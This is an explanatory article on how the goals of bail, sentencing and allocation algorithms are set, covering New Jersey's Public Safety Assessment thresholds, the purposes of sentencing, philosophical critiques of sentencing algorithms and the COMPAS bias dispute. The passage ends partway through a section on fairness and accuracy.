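# Setting the goals of AI systems for sentencing and public policy: what they should optimise and who should decide

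## How a policy algorithm comes to have a goal

A policy algorithm is a fixed procedure, now usually software, that a court or public agency uses to score people, recommend decisions about them or allocate something scarce. Every policy algorithm has an objective, the quantity its builders set it to maximise or minimise. A bail tool may minimise errors in forecasting arrests, and a housing tool may minimise the number of people who sleep outdoors. An objective differs from a purpose, which is what lawmakers or a public body want to achieve, whether or not anyone can measure it. Public safety, for example, is a purpose that nobody can measure directly, so builders use a proxy, a closely related quantity that they can measure, usually arrests.

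Value specification is the process by which people decide an algorithm's objective, including its limits and trade-offs. It rarely happens in one place. A legislature, a court administration, a foundation's statisticians and a county committee may each make part of the choice, and the last parts often look like engineering decisions.

### Kinds of tool and their present use

Risk assessment tools score how likely a person is to be rearrested, be reconvicted or miss court. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) traces them to American parole decisions in the 1920s. COMPAS, a commercial product, is the most disputed. Many American courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for the period between arrest and trial. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed the PSA and provides it free. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use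 it statewide, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* by APPR, an initiative that helps courts adopt the tool.

Judges also see risk scores at sentencing. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) lists 27 US states that use some form of risk assessment in sentencing, and six more where at least one county uses or permits it. The count is approximate for 2026, because several of the paper's sources are more than ten years old and US courts mostly report this use voluntarily.

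Sentence recommenders propose a penalty or a range of penalties, as printed sentencing guidelines already do. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, call guidelines primitive algorithms because they set out how a judge should decide from the facts of the case and the defendant. Lagonsin (2026), in *BarristerAI launches sentencing research tools for lawyers*, describes a recent Australian software product that finds comparable cases, helps to assess the sentencing range and drafts submissions. The source is trade news about a vendor's launch, and the customers are lawyers, not judges. Even so, a range built from past cases has a built-in goal of consistency with past sentences.

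Other tools allocate a scarce resource. An optimiser searches the possible allocations for the one that does best on its objective, while simpler tools rank people. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) gives North American examples: homelessness services that rank clients by predicted vulnerability, and schools that offer help to the students they identify as most likely to drop out.

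The newest systems are language models, which answer questions and draft documents in ordinary prose. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 502 randomly chosen US federal judges in late 2025, of whom 112 replied. Of those, 61.6% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 5.4% used one daily (LawNext, *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work*, 2026). Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. In June 2026 the British government announced AI legal assistants for the Crown Courts and AI tools for judges. Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* (2026) presents them as a response to record backlogs. The same month, *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial* (Mihalovich and Johnson,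 2026) reported that Californian judges were testing an AI assistant, and that people before the courts would not know whether it was reviewing their case. American police departments are also beginning to use AI to draft incident reports from body-camera audio, according to *Critical Case Studies* (Roberts, 2026), written for the Council on Criminal Justice, a policy organisation.

### From purpose to decision: bail in New Jersey

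New Jersey is a useful example of how a goal set in law reaches the courtroom, because the state has published nearly every step. The New Jersey Legislature's *Chapter 31* (2014), the act that reformed bail, begins by stating its purpose. Courts are to rely mainly on release without money bail, while reasonably assuring that defendants come to court, that other people stay safe and that nobody obstructs justice. These aims conflict, since courts could best achieve the last three by jailing every defendant, which would rule out release.

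The act's provision on the tool, *Statewide Pretrial Services Program; risk assessment instrument* (2022) in the New Jersey Revised Statutes, lets the Administrative Director of the Courts choose the instrument. The instrument must be based on data about the risk of missing court and the danger to the community. It need not cover obstruction, which is also one of the act's concerns, so part of the act's purpose is missing from the requirements before any statistician works on the instrument.

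The legislature also imposed constraints, which are limits the system may not cross even when crossing them would better serve its objective. New Jersey's tool may not count certain marijuana charges as risk factors, even if they would make the forecast more accurate, and its recommendations may not discriminate by race, ethnicity, gender or socio-economic status. A ban on discriminatory recommendations does not require anyone to make the jail population more representative. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that New Jersey's jail population fell under the reform, but its racial composition did not change.

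No database records "danger to the community", so the PSA's developers chose to forecast three outcomes that records do contain: a missed court date, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence. Each of these is a target variable, the recorded outcome that a predictive tool learns to forecast. Virginia's sentencing tool instead forecasts a new felony conviction within three years. An arrest that never leads to a conviction therefore counts as a failure under the PSA but not under Virginia's tool.

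APPR describes the training data as about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 American jurisdictions. Researchers searched these cases for the facts that best predicted the three outcomes and kept nine, all about age, the current charge, criminal history and past court attendance. Earlier decisions affect what such records contain. If a judge kept someone in jail, nobody can observe what that person would have done outside, so a tool can learn only from the people judges released. Ludwig and Mullainathan call this the selective labels problem and complain that builders of court algorithms too often ignore it.

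The result is a score from 1 to 6 for missing court, another from 1 to 6 for a new arrest, and a flag for violence. APPR stresses that the PSA does not make recommendations. Somebody must add a threshold, the score at which the advice changes, for example from release to detention. New Jersey's thresholds are in the New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024). A 6 on either scale produces a preliminary "No Release Recommended", which staff change to close monitoring if the law does not allow detention for the charge. Murder and listed firearms charges lead to "No Release Recommended" whatever the score, and some other charges raise the recommendation by one level. These overrides reflect the seriousness of the charge separately from the forecast, because a person with no record who faces a serious violent charge can score very low.

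The same score of 6 has different consequences in other places. In the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, the top score for missing court means a detention hearing. In the *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* from the Superior Court of Calaveras County, in rural California, it means phone check-ins, a monthly office visit and perhaps further conditions, for people listed as 65% likely to appear in court. The comparison is not quite fair, because a matrix like the Californian one applies only after a judge has decided to release the person, but the two places still attach very different advice to the same score.

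Who draws these lines varies. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* gives the job to a local team of judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police, jail and pretrial staff and victim services. The team is to decide everything about the grid in a single meeting, including the colour of each box and the level of release inside it. The guide also notes that a place new to the PSA cannot yet know how often people with a given score will fail there. Ludwig and Mullainathan say that thresholds involve "normative policy judgments", which are made sometimes by the algorithm's builders alone, sometimes by government agencies and sometimes by both together. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies and civil-society groups, likewise treats the detention threshold as a policy decision that only seems technical. Its example is a Californian bill, S.B. 10,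 which would have set up a panel to define "low", "medium" and "high" risk.

People who work with these settings know that they matter. In April 2017, early in the reform, the New Jersey Attorney General (2017) passed on the views of police and prosecutors and asked the courts to modify both the PSA and the decision framework. Five years later the legislature amended the act to deal with certain gun offences, and Grant (2022) issued a revised framework to court staff in the directive that followed, *Criminal Justice Reform*. The legislature had changed the recommendations directly, rather than through the statistics.

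In New Jersey, a judge makes the final decision within 48 hours of the defendant's arrival in jail. The judge must consider the assessment but need not follow it. Detention requires a motion from the prosecutor and, except for a few of the most serious charges, clear and convincing evidence that no set of release conditions would be enough. A score of 6 is therefore not enough on its own to detain a defendant, though it determines what advice the judge sees.

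### The price of detention

A small calculation shows what a threshold contains. Let p be the probability that a defendant will commit an offence if the judge releases him, h the harm that offence would do, and c the cost of detaining him, in the same units as h. Detention prevents an expected harm of p × h and costs c. It is worth its price when

p × h > c, which is the same as p > c/h.

The algorithm recommends detention when a defendant's risk exceeds c/h, where c is the harm of detention and h is the harm of one crime. Corbett-Davies and colleagues derive the same rule for violent crime, with h set at 1, so their threshold is c. If h is 10, the threshold is 10% when c is 1 and 50% when c is 5. The same forecast of 30% risk would therefore lead to detention under the first policy and release under the second.

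The number that changed is a weight, which sets how much one value counts against another in an objective. (Statisticians also use the word for the points a risk tool gives to each fact about a person, but those come from the data, unlike c and h.) The ratio between the weights can also be worked out from a threshold. Ten people who each carry a 10% risk will commit one offence between them on average, so a court with a 10% threshold accepts up to ten detentions to prevent one offence. At 50%, it accepts up to two. Officials who pick a threshold because it looks sensible, or because the jail has a certain number of beds, imply such a ratio even if they never work it out.

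The rule depends on several assumptions:

- Every offence does the same harm and every detention costs the same, although one defendant may lose a job and a home and another neither. Corbett-Davies and colleagues say their results survive without this assumption, but that individual costs are hard to estimate in practice.
- The forecast is accurate, and it describes what the person would do if free.
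- Only immediate effects count. Nothing enters for what jail does to a person's later life or to a neighbourhood. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) warns that a single threshold can fail where such wider effects dominate.
- The judge can only detain or release, and detention prevents the offence completely.
- Harm and liberty fit on one scale, and amounts of them add up across different people.

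The fourth assumption contains a common mistake, which is to treat a risk score as showing whom a measure will help. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (2026) distinguishes acting on those whose risk is highest if nobody intervenes from acting on those whose outcome the intervention would change most. For detention, the two rules select the same people, because a person in jail cannot offend in the community and so detention removes the whole risk. For milder measures, they can select different people. APPR's guide cites two studies in which supervising people who were already likely to succeed either made no difference or made things worse.

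Constraints can also move a threshold. Corbett-Davies and colleagues took public safety as the objective and added a requirement that courts detain the same share of each racial group. The best rule then has a separate threshold for each group, for instance 10% for white defendants and 20% for black defendants. Without the requirement, the best rule applies one threshold to everyone, even though the forecasts and the value of c are the same.

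Weights play a similar role in decisions that don't involve dangerous people, such as allocating housing. Moon and Guha compare strict ranking, in which the neediest group receives everything it requires before the next group receives anything, with a weighted division of the budget. If 50 flats are available for 40 people in the greatest need and 60 in lesser need, ranking houses all 40 and leaves the others a one-in-six chance. If officials instead give the groups weights of 60% and 40%, the neediest have a 75% chance and the others a one-in-three chance. Better data on need would not show which division is right.

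### What people disagree about

Someone who objects to a bail algorithm may think that its goal is wrong, that its goal is missing from the code, or that the people who chose the goal had no right to choose it. Each objection needs a different answer.

Whether there is a right goal is a question about values. In the bail example, the question is whether some ratio of c to h is correct, or whether it is a mistake to trade a person's liberty against a stranger's safety at any fixed rate. The question is harder for sentencing, because a sentence is also supposed to reflect how blameworthy the offender is and what they deserve, and the purposes of punishment conflict.

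Whether anyone can state the goal to a machine depends partly on what can be measured. Legislators might agree entirely on what they mean by danger and still have only arrest records to give a programmer.

Who may set an algorithm's goal is a question of legitimacy, the right of a decision-maker or process to settle a matter for people who disagree with the result. A software company, a committee of county officials and an elected legislature could all set a risk threshold of 10%. A defendant with a 12% risk would get the same score and recommendation in each case, but would have different grounds for complaint depending on who set the threshold.

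## What sentencing is for, and whether it can be one goal

A sentence comes after conviction, and lawmakers want more from it than from bail. Their aims usually fall under five headings:

- Retribution is the punishment an offender deserves for a past wrong, in proportion to how serious the wrong was. Retributivists think that desert justifies punishment even if it prevents no further crime.
- Deterrence prevents crime through fear of punishment. Specific deterrence works on the offender, and general deterrence on anyone else who might commit the same crime.
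- Incapacitation prevents crime by physically restraining the offender, usually in prison.
- Rehabilitation prevents crime by treating its causes in the offender's life, such as addiction.
- Reparation makes the offender repair the harm, for example by compensating the victim.

Frase's *Punishment purposes* calls deterrence, incapacitation and rehabilitation utilitarian, because only their good effects justify them. Each works only under certain conditions. Incapacitation, for example, prevents crime only if courts can tell who is dangerous, if prison does not make those people worse, and if nobody takes their place outside, as another dealer may when a drug dealer is jailed.

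### Two lists without a ranking

In section 57 of the *Sentencing Act 2020*, Parliament set out five purposes of sentencing for adults in England and Wales. Courts "must have regard to" the punishment of offenders, the reduction of crime, reform and rehabilitation, the protection of the public, and reparation. Parliament did not rank or weight these purposes. An amendment in force since March 2026 adds that the public includes victims of crime, but it does not set how much protection should count against the other four purposes. Guidelines narrow the judge's choice of sentence, since courts must follow them unless that would be contrary to the interests of justice. Even so, LexisNexis' *Sentencing powers*, a guide for lawyers, advises courts to consider which of the five purposes they want a particular sentence to achieve.

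Congress produced a similar list in 18 U.S.C. 3553(a), the US federal sentencing statute. Judges must consider the need for a sentence to reflect the seriousness of the offence and provide just punishment, to deter crime, to protect the public from the defendant, and to provide training or treatment. They must also impose a sentence "sufficient, but not greater than necessary" for these purposes. That rule helps little when protecting the public requires a longer sentence than just punishment does. Frase complains that the US Sentencing Commission, which writes the federal guidelines, chose not to define the purposes or explain how to apply them, and so left judges to invoke whichever they preferred.

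Legislatures can rank the purposes of sentencing. English law makes preventing offending the principal aim of the youth justice system for offenders under 18, although courts must also consider the child's welfare. For people aged 18 or over when convicted, the law lists five purposes without naming a main one.

### One burglar, five answers

Suppose a 19-year-old in England breaks into an empty house and takes a laptop and some jewellery. An older man pressed him into it, and a psychologist finds him immature for his age. He is addicted to drugs, has a previous conviction for burglary, and scores high on a risk assessment. The table shows what a judge who cared about only one purpose might do. The terms are invented for illustration.

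| Purpose | What matters most about the case | Likely sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Retribution | The harm done, and his reduced culpability | 9 months in custody |
| Deterrence | Whether other burglars would hear of the sentence and respond to it | 18 months, if longer terms deter |
| Incapacitation | His high risk of reoffending | 3 years in custody |
| Rehabilitation | His addiction and immaturity | Drug treatment in the community |
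| Reparation | The householder's loss | Compensation, paid from a job he can keep |

The same fact about an offender can justify both a shorter and a longer sentence. A young burglar's immaturity makes him less blameworthy, so he deserves a shorter sentence, but it may also make him more likely to offend again, which justifies a longer one if the aim is incapacitation. English courts assess the seriousness of an offence by the offender's culpability and the harm he caused, intended or might have foreseen. His risk of committing another burglary is not part of that assessment, though an earlier conviction can count as an aggravating factor.

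The *Sentencing Act 2026* sharpens the conflict by creating a presumption that courts will suspend custodial sentences of 12 months or less. An offender with a suspended sentence stays out of custody unless he offends again or breaks its conditions. The presumption covers convictions from 22 March 2026, according to the Sentencing Council, which writes the guidelines for England and Wales. The retributive judge's nine-month sentence would therefore normally be suspended. A judge who wanted the burglar in custody would have a reason to go above 12 months or look for an exception. One exception applies where suspension would put a particular individual at significant risk of harm, which is different from a general likelihood that he will burgle strangers.

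A forecast made a comparable difference to a sentence in Wisconsin in 2013. Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, and the lawyers on both sides had agreed on a year in the county jail. The judge read a COMPAS forecast of Zilly's risk of reoffending and thought it "about as bad as it could be". The judge then overturned the deal and sentenced him to two years in state prison, though the theft was no more serious than when the lawyers made the deal.

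### The argument against a single objective

The burglar's case suggests an argument that no single objective can be the right one for a sentencing algorithm. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The purposes of sentencing call for different sentences in the same case.
2. Desert is a limit on punishment, or a duty to punish, and is not a quantity to maximise.
3. People have no agreed scale for trading one purpose against another.
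4. Therefore, no single objective captures what the law wants from a sentence.

The purposes of sentencing can conflict. Frase gives the example of two first-time offenders who commit the same crime. One is remorseful, has a strong family and is unlikely to reoffend, while the other is much riskier. Sending only the riskier one to prison saves money and protects the public, but it gives equally blameworthy people unequal punishments. The purposes agree in some cases, such as that of a dangerous murderer, but an algorithm also has to handle cases where they conflict.

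The claim about desert is more contentious. If the goal were to maximise deserved punishment, a country would do better the more crime it had to punish. A court would also have a reason to punish one offender more than they deserved if the publicity helped to catch two others. Most retributivists reject this because they think a court owes each offender the punishment that person deserves, so the excess wrongs the first offender whatever happens to the other two.

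Utilitarians, who judge actions by their effects on everyone's welfare, can reject this premise. They see all five purposes as means to one end, so for them there is a single objective and the only difficulty is calculating it. *Sentencing algorithms and equal consideration of interests* (2026) defends sentencing algorithms using Peter Singer's utilitarian ethics. The argument against a single objective gives a convinced utilitarian no reason to change their mind. It has more force against a government that wants to automate existing law, because Parliament and Congress both list punishment as a purpose separate from crime reduction.

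The lack of an agreed scale is not enough to prove the argument. Researchers have used surveys to put numbers on liberty, and a number could be right even if people disagree about it. But a programmer who writes one into a sentencing tool takes a side in a dispute that the legislature left open.

### Weights, rankings and ranges

One reply is to give each purpose a weight and add up the results. Suppose that the burglar deserves d months in custody, that each month inside prevents crime worth b, and that the injustice of departing from what he deserves grows with the square of the gap, multiplied by a weight k. The algorithm then chooses the term s that maximises

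b × s − k × (s − d)².

Lengthening the sentence is worthwhile until the benefit of a little more time, b, equals the extra injustice, 2k(s − d). The best sentence is therefore

s = d + b/(2k).

If the deserved term, d, is 9 months and b is 6, the algorithm recommends 12 months when k, the weight on desert, is 1, and 21 months when k is ¼. The formula is coherent, so conflicting purposes can fit into one objective. But the sentence depends heavily on k, and neither statute gives a value for it. The formula also recommends more than the deserved term whenever custody prevents any crime. A judge who treats desert as a limit would reject any sentence above 9 months, whatever the weights. The formula would satisfy that judge only if k were infinite, and crime prevention would then have no effect on the sentence.

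Ranking the purposes strictly avoids having to weight them. The algorithm would satisfy the most important purpose first and use the next only to break ties. If crime reduction came first, the burglar would serve an extra year for a tiny fall in his chance of reoffending. If giving him exactly the sentence he deserved came first, his risk and his addiction would hardly ever matter, because two different sentences are rarely equally deserved.

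The Danish philosopher Ryberg (2023), in *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence*, finds the same problem within retribution. He distinguishes relative proportionality, which requires equal sentences for equally serious crimes, from absolute proportionality, which requires the right amount of punishment for each crime. If relative proportionality always takes priority, then once one petty thief has received 20 years, the next must get 20 years too. Giving absolute proportionality priority means that a reform counts as an improvement if it moves the average sentence very slightly towards the right level, even if judges begin to sentence identical cases very differently. Ryberg concludes that anyone who values both has to weigh them, and he knows of nobody who has worked out how.

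Under limiting retributivism, a theory associated with the American legal scholar Norval Morris, desert sets a lower and an upper limit, and the other purposes determine the sentence within those limits. Frase defends the theory and reports that most American states with sentencing guidelines use some version of it. He adds a principle of parsimony, which favours the least severe sentence that will achieve its purposes, because harsh sentences are expensive, usually harm the offender and often prevent little crime.

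If the burglar deserves between 6 and 15 months, a judge concerned with rehabilitation might choose a suspended term of 6 months with drug treatment, and a judge concerned with incapacitation might choose 15 months, but neither could choose three years. This fits the retributivist's claim that no amount of crime prevention can justify punishing someone more than they deserve. An algorithm would treat the two limits as constraints and optimise for another goal within them.

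Under this theory, somebody must still decide which purpose governs inside the range and where its limits are. Desert would have almost no influence on the burglar's sentence if the range were 1 to 60 months, while a range of 8 to 10 months would leave little room for any other purpose. Choosing the width of the range therefore settles much of what choosing k settled in the formula.

In *Preventive Justice*, the American law professor Slobogin (2021) proposes basing the range on desert and having a parole board decide when within it to release the prisoner. The board would have to release him at the low end unless a risk assessment tool found a high risk of violent crime. It could keep him longer only to prevent him from committing further crimes, so a judge could not add months to deter other people. The 19-year-old would probably be released at the first opportunity, because his high risk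 is of burgling empty houses rather than of violent crime.

Slobogin's main aim is to shrink the American prison population. He points to an audit of prisons in three states which estimated that about half the prisoners would go free if danger to the community were the only reason to hold them. He argues that politicians and voters will not accept releases on that scale without some assurance that those released will not commit serious crimes. He also thinks a statistical tool would limit judges' and parole boards' discretion, which might otherwise work against people of colour.

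Critics of risk-based sentencing object that a prediction cannot make a past crime worse, so any time added because of a prediction is not punishment for that crime. Limiting retributivists reply that every sentence in the range is one the offender may deserve. This is a reasonable defence of the sentence's length, but a weaker answer to a prisoner who asks why he is still inside when an equally guilty man has gone home, since the reason is a tool's prediction that he will commit a violent crime. There is also a more practical problem. Inconclusive research that Slobogin himself cites suggests that prison makes some people more likely to offend. If so, holding the riskiest people longer prevents crime during the extra months but may cause more crime afterwards.

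### How to tell whether an algorithm sentences well

Malaysian courts have already used programs that recommend sentences in rape and drug possession cases. A court choosing between two such programs would presumably want the one that recommends better sentences, but Ryberg (2024) argues in *Criminal Justice and Artificial Intelligence* that in realistic cases nobody can yet say which one that is. He assumes for the sake of argument that engineers have solved the problems of bias, secrecy and cost, and compares programs only by the sentences they recommend.

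If a court chooses the program that comes closest to what human judges would do, the program may repeat their mistakes. When a judge's prejudice turns a proper sentence of six months into eight, a program that recommends eight has copied the error. Nobody wants software that reads medical scans to repeat radiologists' mistakes, and Ryberg sees no reason to hold sentencing software to a lower standard.

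The court could instead prefer the program whose sentences fit the best ethical theory of punishment. Ryberg thinks this is right in principle but of little use at present. Philosophers disagree about which theory is best, and the leading theories do not specify exact sentences. A utilitarian would need to know whether six or seven months for a given thief has better consequences, and the evidence is rarely that precise. Retributivists mostly explain how to rank crimes and punishments, but a court could punish robbery more than theft and still give either one year or twenty for robbery.

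Many theorists of both kinds agree that courts now punish too severely. Andreas von Hirsch, a leading retributivist, thinks that even the worst crimes should seldom lead to more than five years in prison. That suggests preferring the more lenient program. Taken literally, this test would always favour a program that punished nobody, so it can only work for programs fairly close to current practice. Even then, it can be unclear which program is more lenient. Ryberg imagines one program that recommends 3, 6 and 8 months for three offenders and another that recommends 4, 3 and 9, where all six sentences are too long. The second program's total is lower, at 16 months rather than 17, but it treats two of the three offenders more harshly. Ryberg knows of no retributivist who has explained how to compare such patterns.

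The philosopher Thomas Douglas suggested a way round the disagreement, in which experts with different theories would each name the best sentence for a range of cases, and courts would prefer the program closest to the experts' average. Ryberg (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Assessment of Sentencing Algorithms*, objects with the example of a crime for which a utilitarian expert recommends one year and a retributivist recommends three. The average is two years, which both experts think is wrong. Averaging also fails if one expert recommends prison and another recommends an alternative. But Douglas offered the average as a rule of thumb, and it has some merit as one. If one of the two experts is right and the court can't tell which, a two-year sentence is wrong by one year, while a court that picks one expert's answer may be wrong by two.

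Vincent Chiao, a legal theorist who favours algorithmic help for judges, would compare computers with existing courts, not with an unrealised ideal. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, a chapter in the same book as Chiao's, accepts that small improvements are worth having but replies that calling something an improvement requires some idea of the goal. This is true, but the idea can be modest. If a program's recommendation changes when only the defendant's race changes, the program is faulty, and a court can know this without knowing the correct sentence. Ryberg's own example of the prejudiced judge depends on that kind of judgement. His problem remains when two programs both treat like cases alike, but one recommends six months for burglary and the other eight.

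### Copying past sentences

A designer who can't say what the correct sentence is might train a program to predict what judges usually do. Court records of past sentences would give the program a clear target variable. In *AI-assisted Penal Sentencing*, Poama names several authors, including Chiao, who have proposed something like this, and points out that the algorithm would predict the behaviour of judges rather than offenders.

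In Chiao's version, as Ryberg describes it, officials build a large database of cases and sentences. A judge enters the facts of a new case, and the program shows how the judge and colleagues have tended to sentence similar ones. The judge is free to depart from that pattern but must give reasons for the sentence, which is then added to the database. The aim is to reduce sentencing disparity. One study in Nebraska found a judge who gave drug offenders twice as many months in prison as a colleague did in similar cases.

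Consistency of this kind is easy to measure, but it is worth less if the average sentence is wrong. Suppose five judges would sentence the same burglar to 12, 15, 18, 21 and 24 months, and the program draws them towards the average, to 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20. If 18 months is the right sentence, the average error falls from 3.6 months to 1.2. If the right sentence is 9 months, the average error stays at 9 months. The program has taken four months off the harshest sentence and added four to the most lenient, which was closest to right.

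Ryberg uses this pattern to argue that greater uniformity is not necessarily an improvement. He mentions a possible answer in a footnote. If each additional month of undeserved custody is worse than the one before, sparing the worst-treated offender four months matters more than adding four to the best-treated. Squaring the errors, as in the formula for a weighted sum, gives this result. Ryberg finds the view hard to justify and has never seen anyone defend it, but it does not seem absurd, and people who dislike disparity may have something like it in mind. Uniform sentences could also increase public confidence in the courts. Ryberg replies that this is an empirical question, and that the public may not notice disparity unless it follows an obvious pattern, such as harsher sentences for a minority.

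The program may make sentencing more consistent, but it also reproduces the values of the judges it learns from. If judges have been lenient to the young, as they have in Virginia, or too harsh on burglars, its recommendations will be lenient or harsh in the same way. Those recommendations will then influence the sentences that later enter the database. Frase observes that consistency means nothing until someone says which principles should make two cases count as similar. A designer has to decide this when choosing which facts the judge enters.

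Officials could train the program on the sentences that past offenders ought to have received, if they could agree on them. Ryberg calls the choice between real and ideal sentences a dilemma. Training on real sentences is practical but may not make sentencing more just, while a program trained on ideal sentences would probably differ too much from current practice for any government to accept. For example, a program built on von Hirsch's five-year limit would radically change sentencing for serious crime in every Western country.

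### Whether a sentence must condemn

All these proposals treat a good sentence as the right amount of punishment. Some philosophers think it also matters what a sentence expresses. Joel Feinberg argued that punishment expresses a community's disapproval, which is part of what distinguishes a fine from a tax. Isaac Taylor extends this idea to the process of sentencing. He imagines one judge who weighs each case herself and another who always adopts an algorithm's recommendation. Both judges give the same sentences. Taylor thinks the second judge still fails to condemn the offender because the decision isn't really his, so a longer sentence from him doesn't express a view that the crime was worse.

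Taylor wants people who can speak for the political community to keep meaningful control over sentences, but he does not conclude that courts must avoid algorithms. Those people could be judges, or officials in a public agency that designs the algorithm. If a private company designed it, the company would need to follow strict public instructions. Taylor also worries that machine learning may leave nobody able to answer for what the program recommends.

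Ryberg doubts that sentencing needs to express condemnation, and also doubts that using an algorithm would prevent it from doing so. The conviction and the punishment already condemn the offender, so it isn't clear what a further condemnation would add. And judges often impose sentences they did not work out themselves. In countries with fixed fines for shoplifting, for example, a judge who imposes one can still tell the shoplifter that he did wrong. Ryberg also imagines a president who apologises to the victims of past state misconduct and uses an algorithm to calculate their compensation. Few people would say the calculation made the apology insincere.

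The fixed fine is a good answer to the claim that a judge must work out the sentence personally. It is a weaker answer to Taylor's requirement of public control, because a legislature set the fine and voters can hold legislators responsible for it. But perhaps nobody chose the extra six months that a commercial program recommends for a burglar. If Taylor is right, no change to a program's objective would be enough, since his two judges hand down identical sentences. The legislature would need rules about who builds the program and who answers for it.

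## When the tool predicts something other than what the law cares about

Even if lawmakers agreed on a single purpose for sentencing, such as preventing serious violence, a risk assessment tool could only learn to forecast something that police or courts record. The target variable can fail to match the law's purpose in four ways:

- Mismeasurement. The record is a poor measure of the outcome. Arrests, for example, miss every offence that police never detect and include some people who did nothing.
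- Wrong outcome. The tool forecasts something other than what the decision depends on. A judge worried about serious violence may get a forecast of any new arrest, including one for driving with an expired licence.
- Missing outcomes. The tool forecasts something relevant, but other things matter too. A sentence should also reflect what the offender deserves, which no forecast covers.
- Misplaced tool. Officials use the tool for a decision, or in a place, for which nobody designed it.

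Social scientists call a test valid if it measures what its users think it measures. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) applies this idea to predictive tools and proposes questions for agencies to discuss before deciding whether to build one. Social scientists also often rely on proxies. But *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) points out that social scientists mostly study groups, whereas a court uses the proxy to decide what happens to one person.

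### Equal offending, unequal arrests

Mismeasurement is hard to notice because an affected tool can still pass every test against the records. Suppose, for simplicity, that police arrest only offenders, and that two neighbourhoods have the same number of offenders but police patrol one more heavily.

| | Neighbourhood A | Neighbourhood B |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Residents who offend | 300 | 300 |
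| Share of offenders whom police arrest | 50% | 25% |
| Residents with an arrest | 150 | 75 |
| Risk of arrest | 15% | 7.5% |

A tool that uses only people's addresses will assign everyone in A a 15% risk of arrest and everyone in B a 7.5% risk. With a threshold of 10%, it will recommend detaining everyone in A and nobody in B, even though the two groups offend at the same rate. The forecasts of arrest are exactly right, and training the tool on more arrests would not change them.

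Dividing each arrest rate by the share of offenders whom police catch would give the correct figure of 30% for both. Nobody knows that share, because an offence that police never hear about leaves no record, though surveys can help estimate it for some crimes. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) cites American figures in which black people make up 29% of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users.

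Extra information can even make a tool worse. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai quote an example from Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, in which two people have the same arrest record but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person has probably committed fewer offences, since police there detect a larger share of them, but is more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood to the tool therefore makes it better at predicting arrest but worse at predicting offending.

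### COMPAS and the ProPublica investigation

COMPAS, which influenced Paul Zilly's sentence in Wisconsin, has all four faults. Northpointe, now called equivant, designed it to help corrections officials place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) describes its two-part report, which draws on the offender's criminal file and an interview. The needs assessment covers matters such as employment, housing and drug use. The risk assessment gives separate scores from 1 to 10 for pretrial, general and violent recidivism.

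According to Northpointe's user guide, the company built the recidivism score to predict a new misdemeanour or felony within two years. Misdemeanours are minor offences, so shoplifting and armed robbery count equally as reoffending. In practice, a new arrest stands in for a new offence.

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation by the American non-profit newsroom ProPublica, compared the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with any new charges against them over the next two years. Of the defendants COMPAS rated likely to reoffend, 61% were arrested again. Of those it rated likely to commit a violent crime, only 20% did so.

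In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) found that COMPAS's forecasts of general reoffending were correct about equally often for both races, at 59% for white defendants and 63% for black defendants. But COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants, and it more often gave white defendants a low score that proved wrong. After the journalists allowed for criminal history, later offending, age and gender, black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score for general reoffending and 77% more likely to get one for violence.

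Northpointe did not publish the calculations behind its COMPAS score, though it told ProPublica that they included education and whether the defendant had a job. The score uses answers to 137 questions. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which people with little or no experience of criminal justice predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, and a simple formula using two facts about the defendant did nearly as well.

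*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica's data contained too many reoffenders, because the journalists had applied a two-year cut-off only to people without a new arrest. Correcting this reduces the reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%, and the 61% figure is probably too high as well. The correction has little effect on the rates of false alarms and missed reoffenders, so the racial gap in those rates remains.

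According to the philosopher Pruss's summary in *Mechanical Jurisprudence and Domain Distortion*, the company disputed the charge of bias on the grounds that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. ProPublica answered that this does not make the tool unbiased for members of the group it more often labels wrongly. Both sides' figures can be right, because no imperfect tool can pass both tests when the groups' rearrest rates differ.

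But both sides checked the scores against arrests. The forecasts in the example of the two neighbourhoods would pass Northpointe's test, since a person with a forecast of 15% has a 15% chance of arrest. If police are more likely to arrest black offenders than white ones, black and white people with the same score could be rearrested at the same rate but offend at different rates.

### Does fairness make the tool less accurate?

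Corbett-Davies and colleagues argued that making a risk tool satisfy common definitions of fairness somewhat reduces public safety. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that the tool becomes less accurate only at predicting rearrest, and that rearrest is the wrong outcome to care about. They tested the effect of fairness constraints in three steps, using data that ProPublica published.

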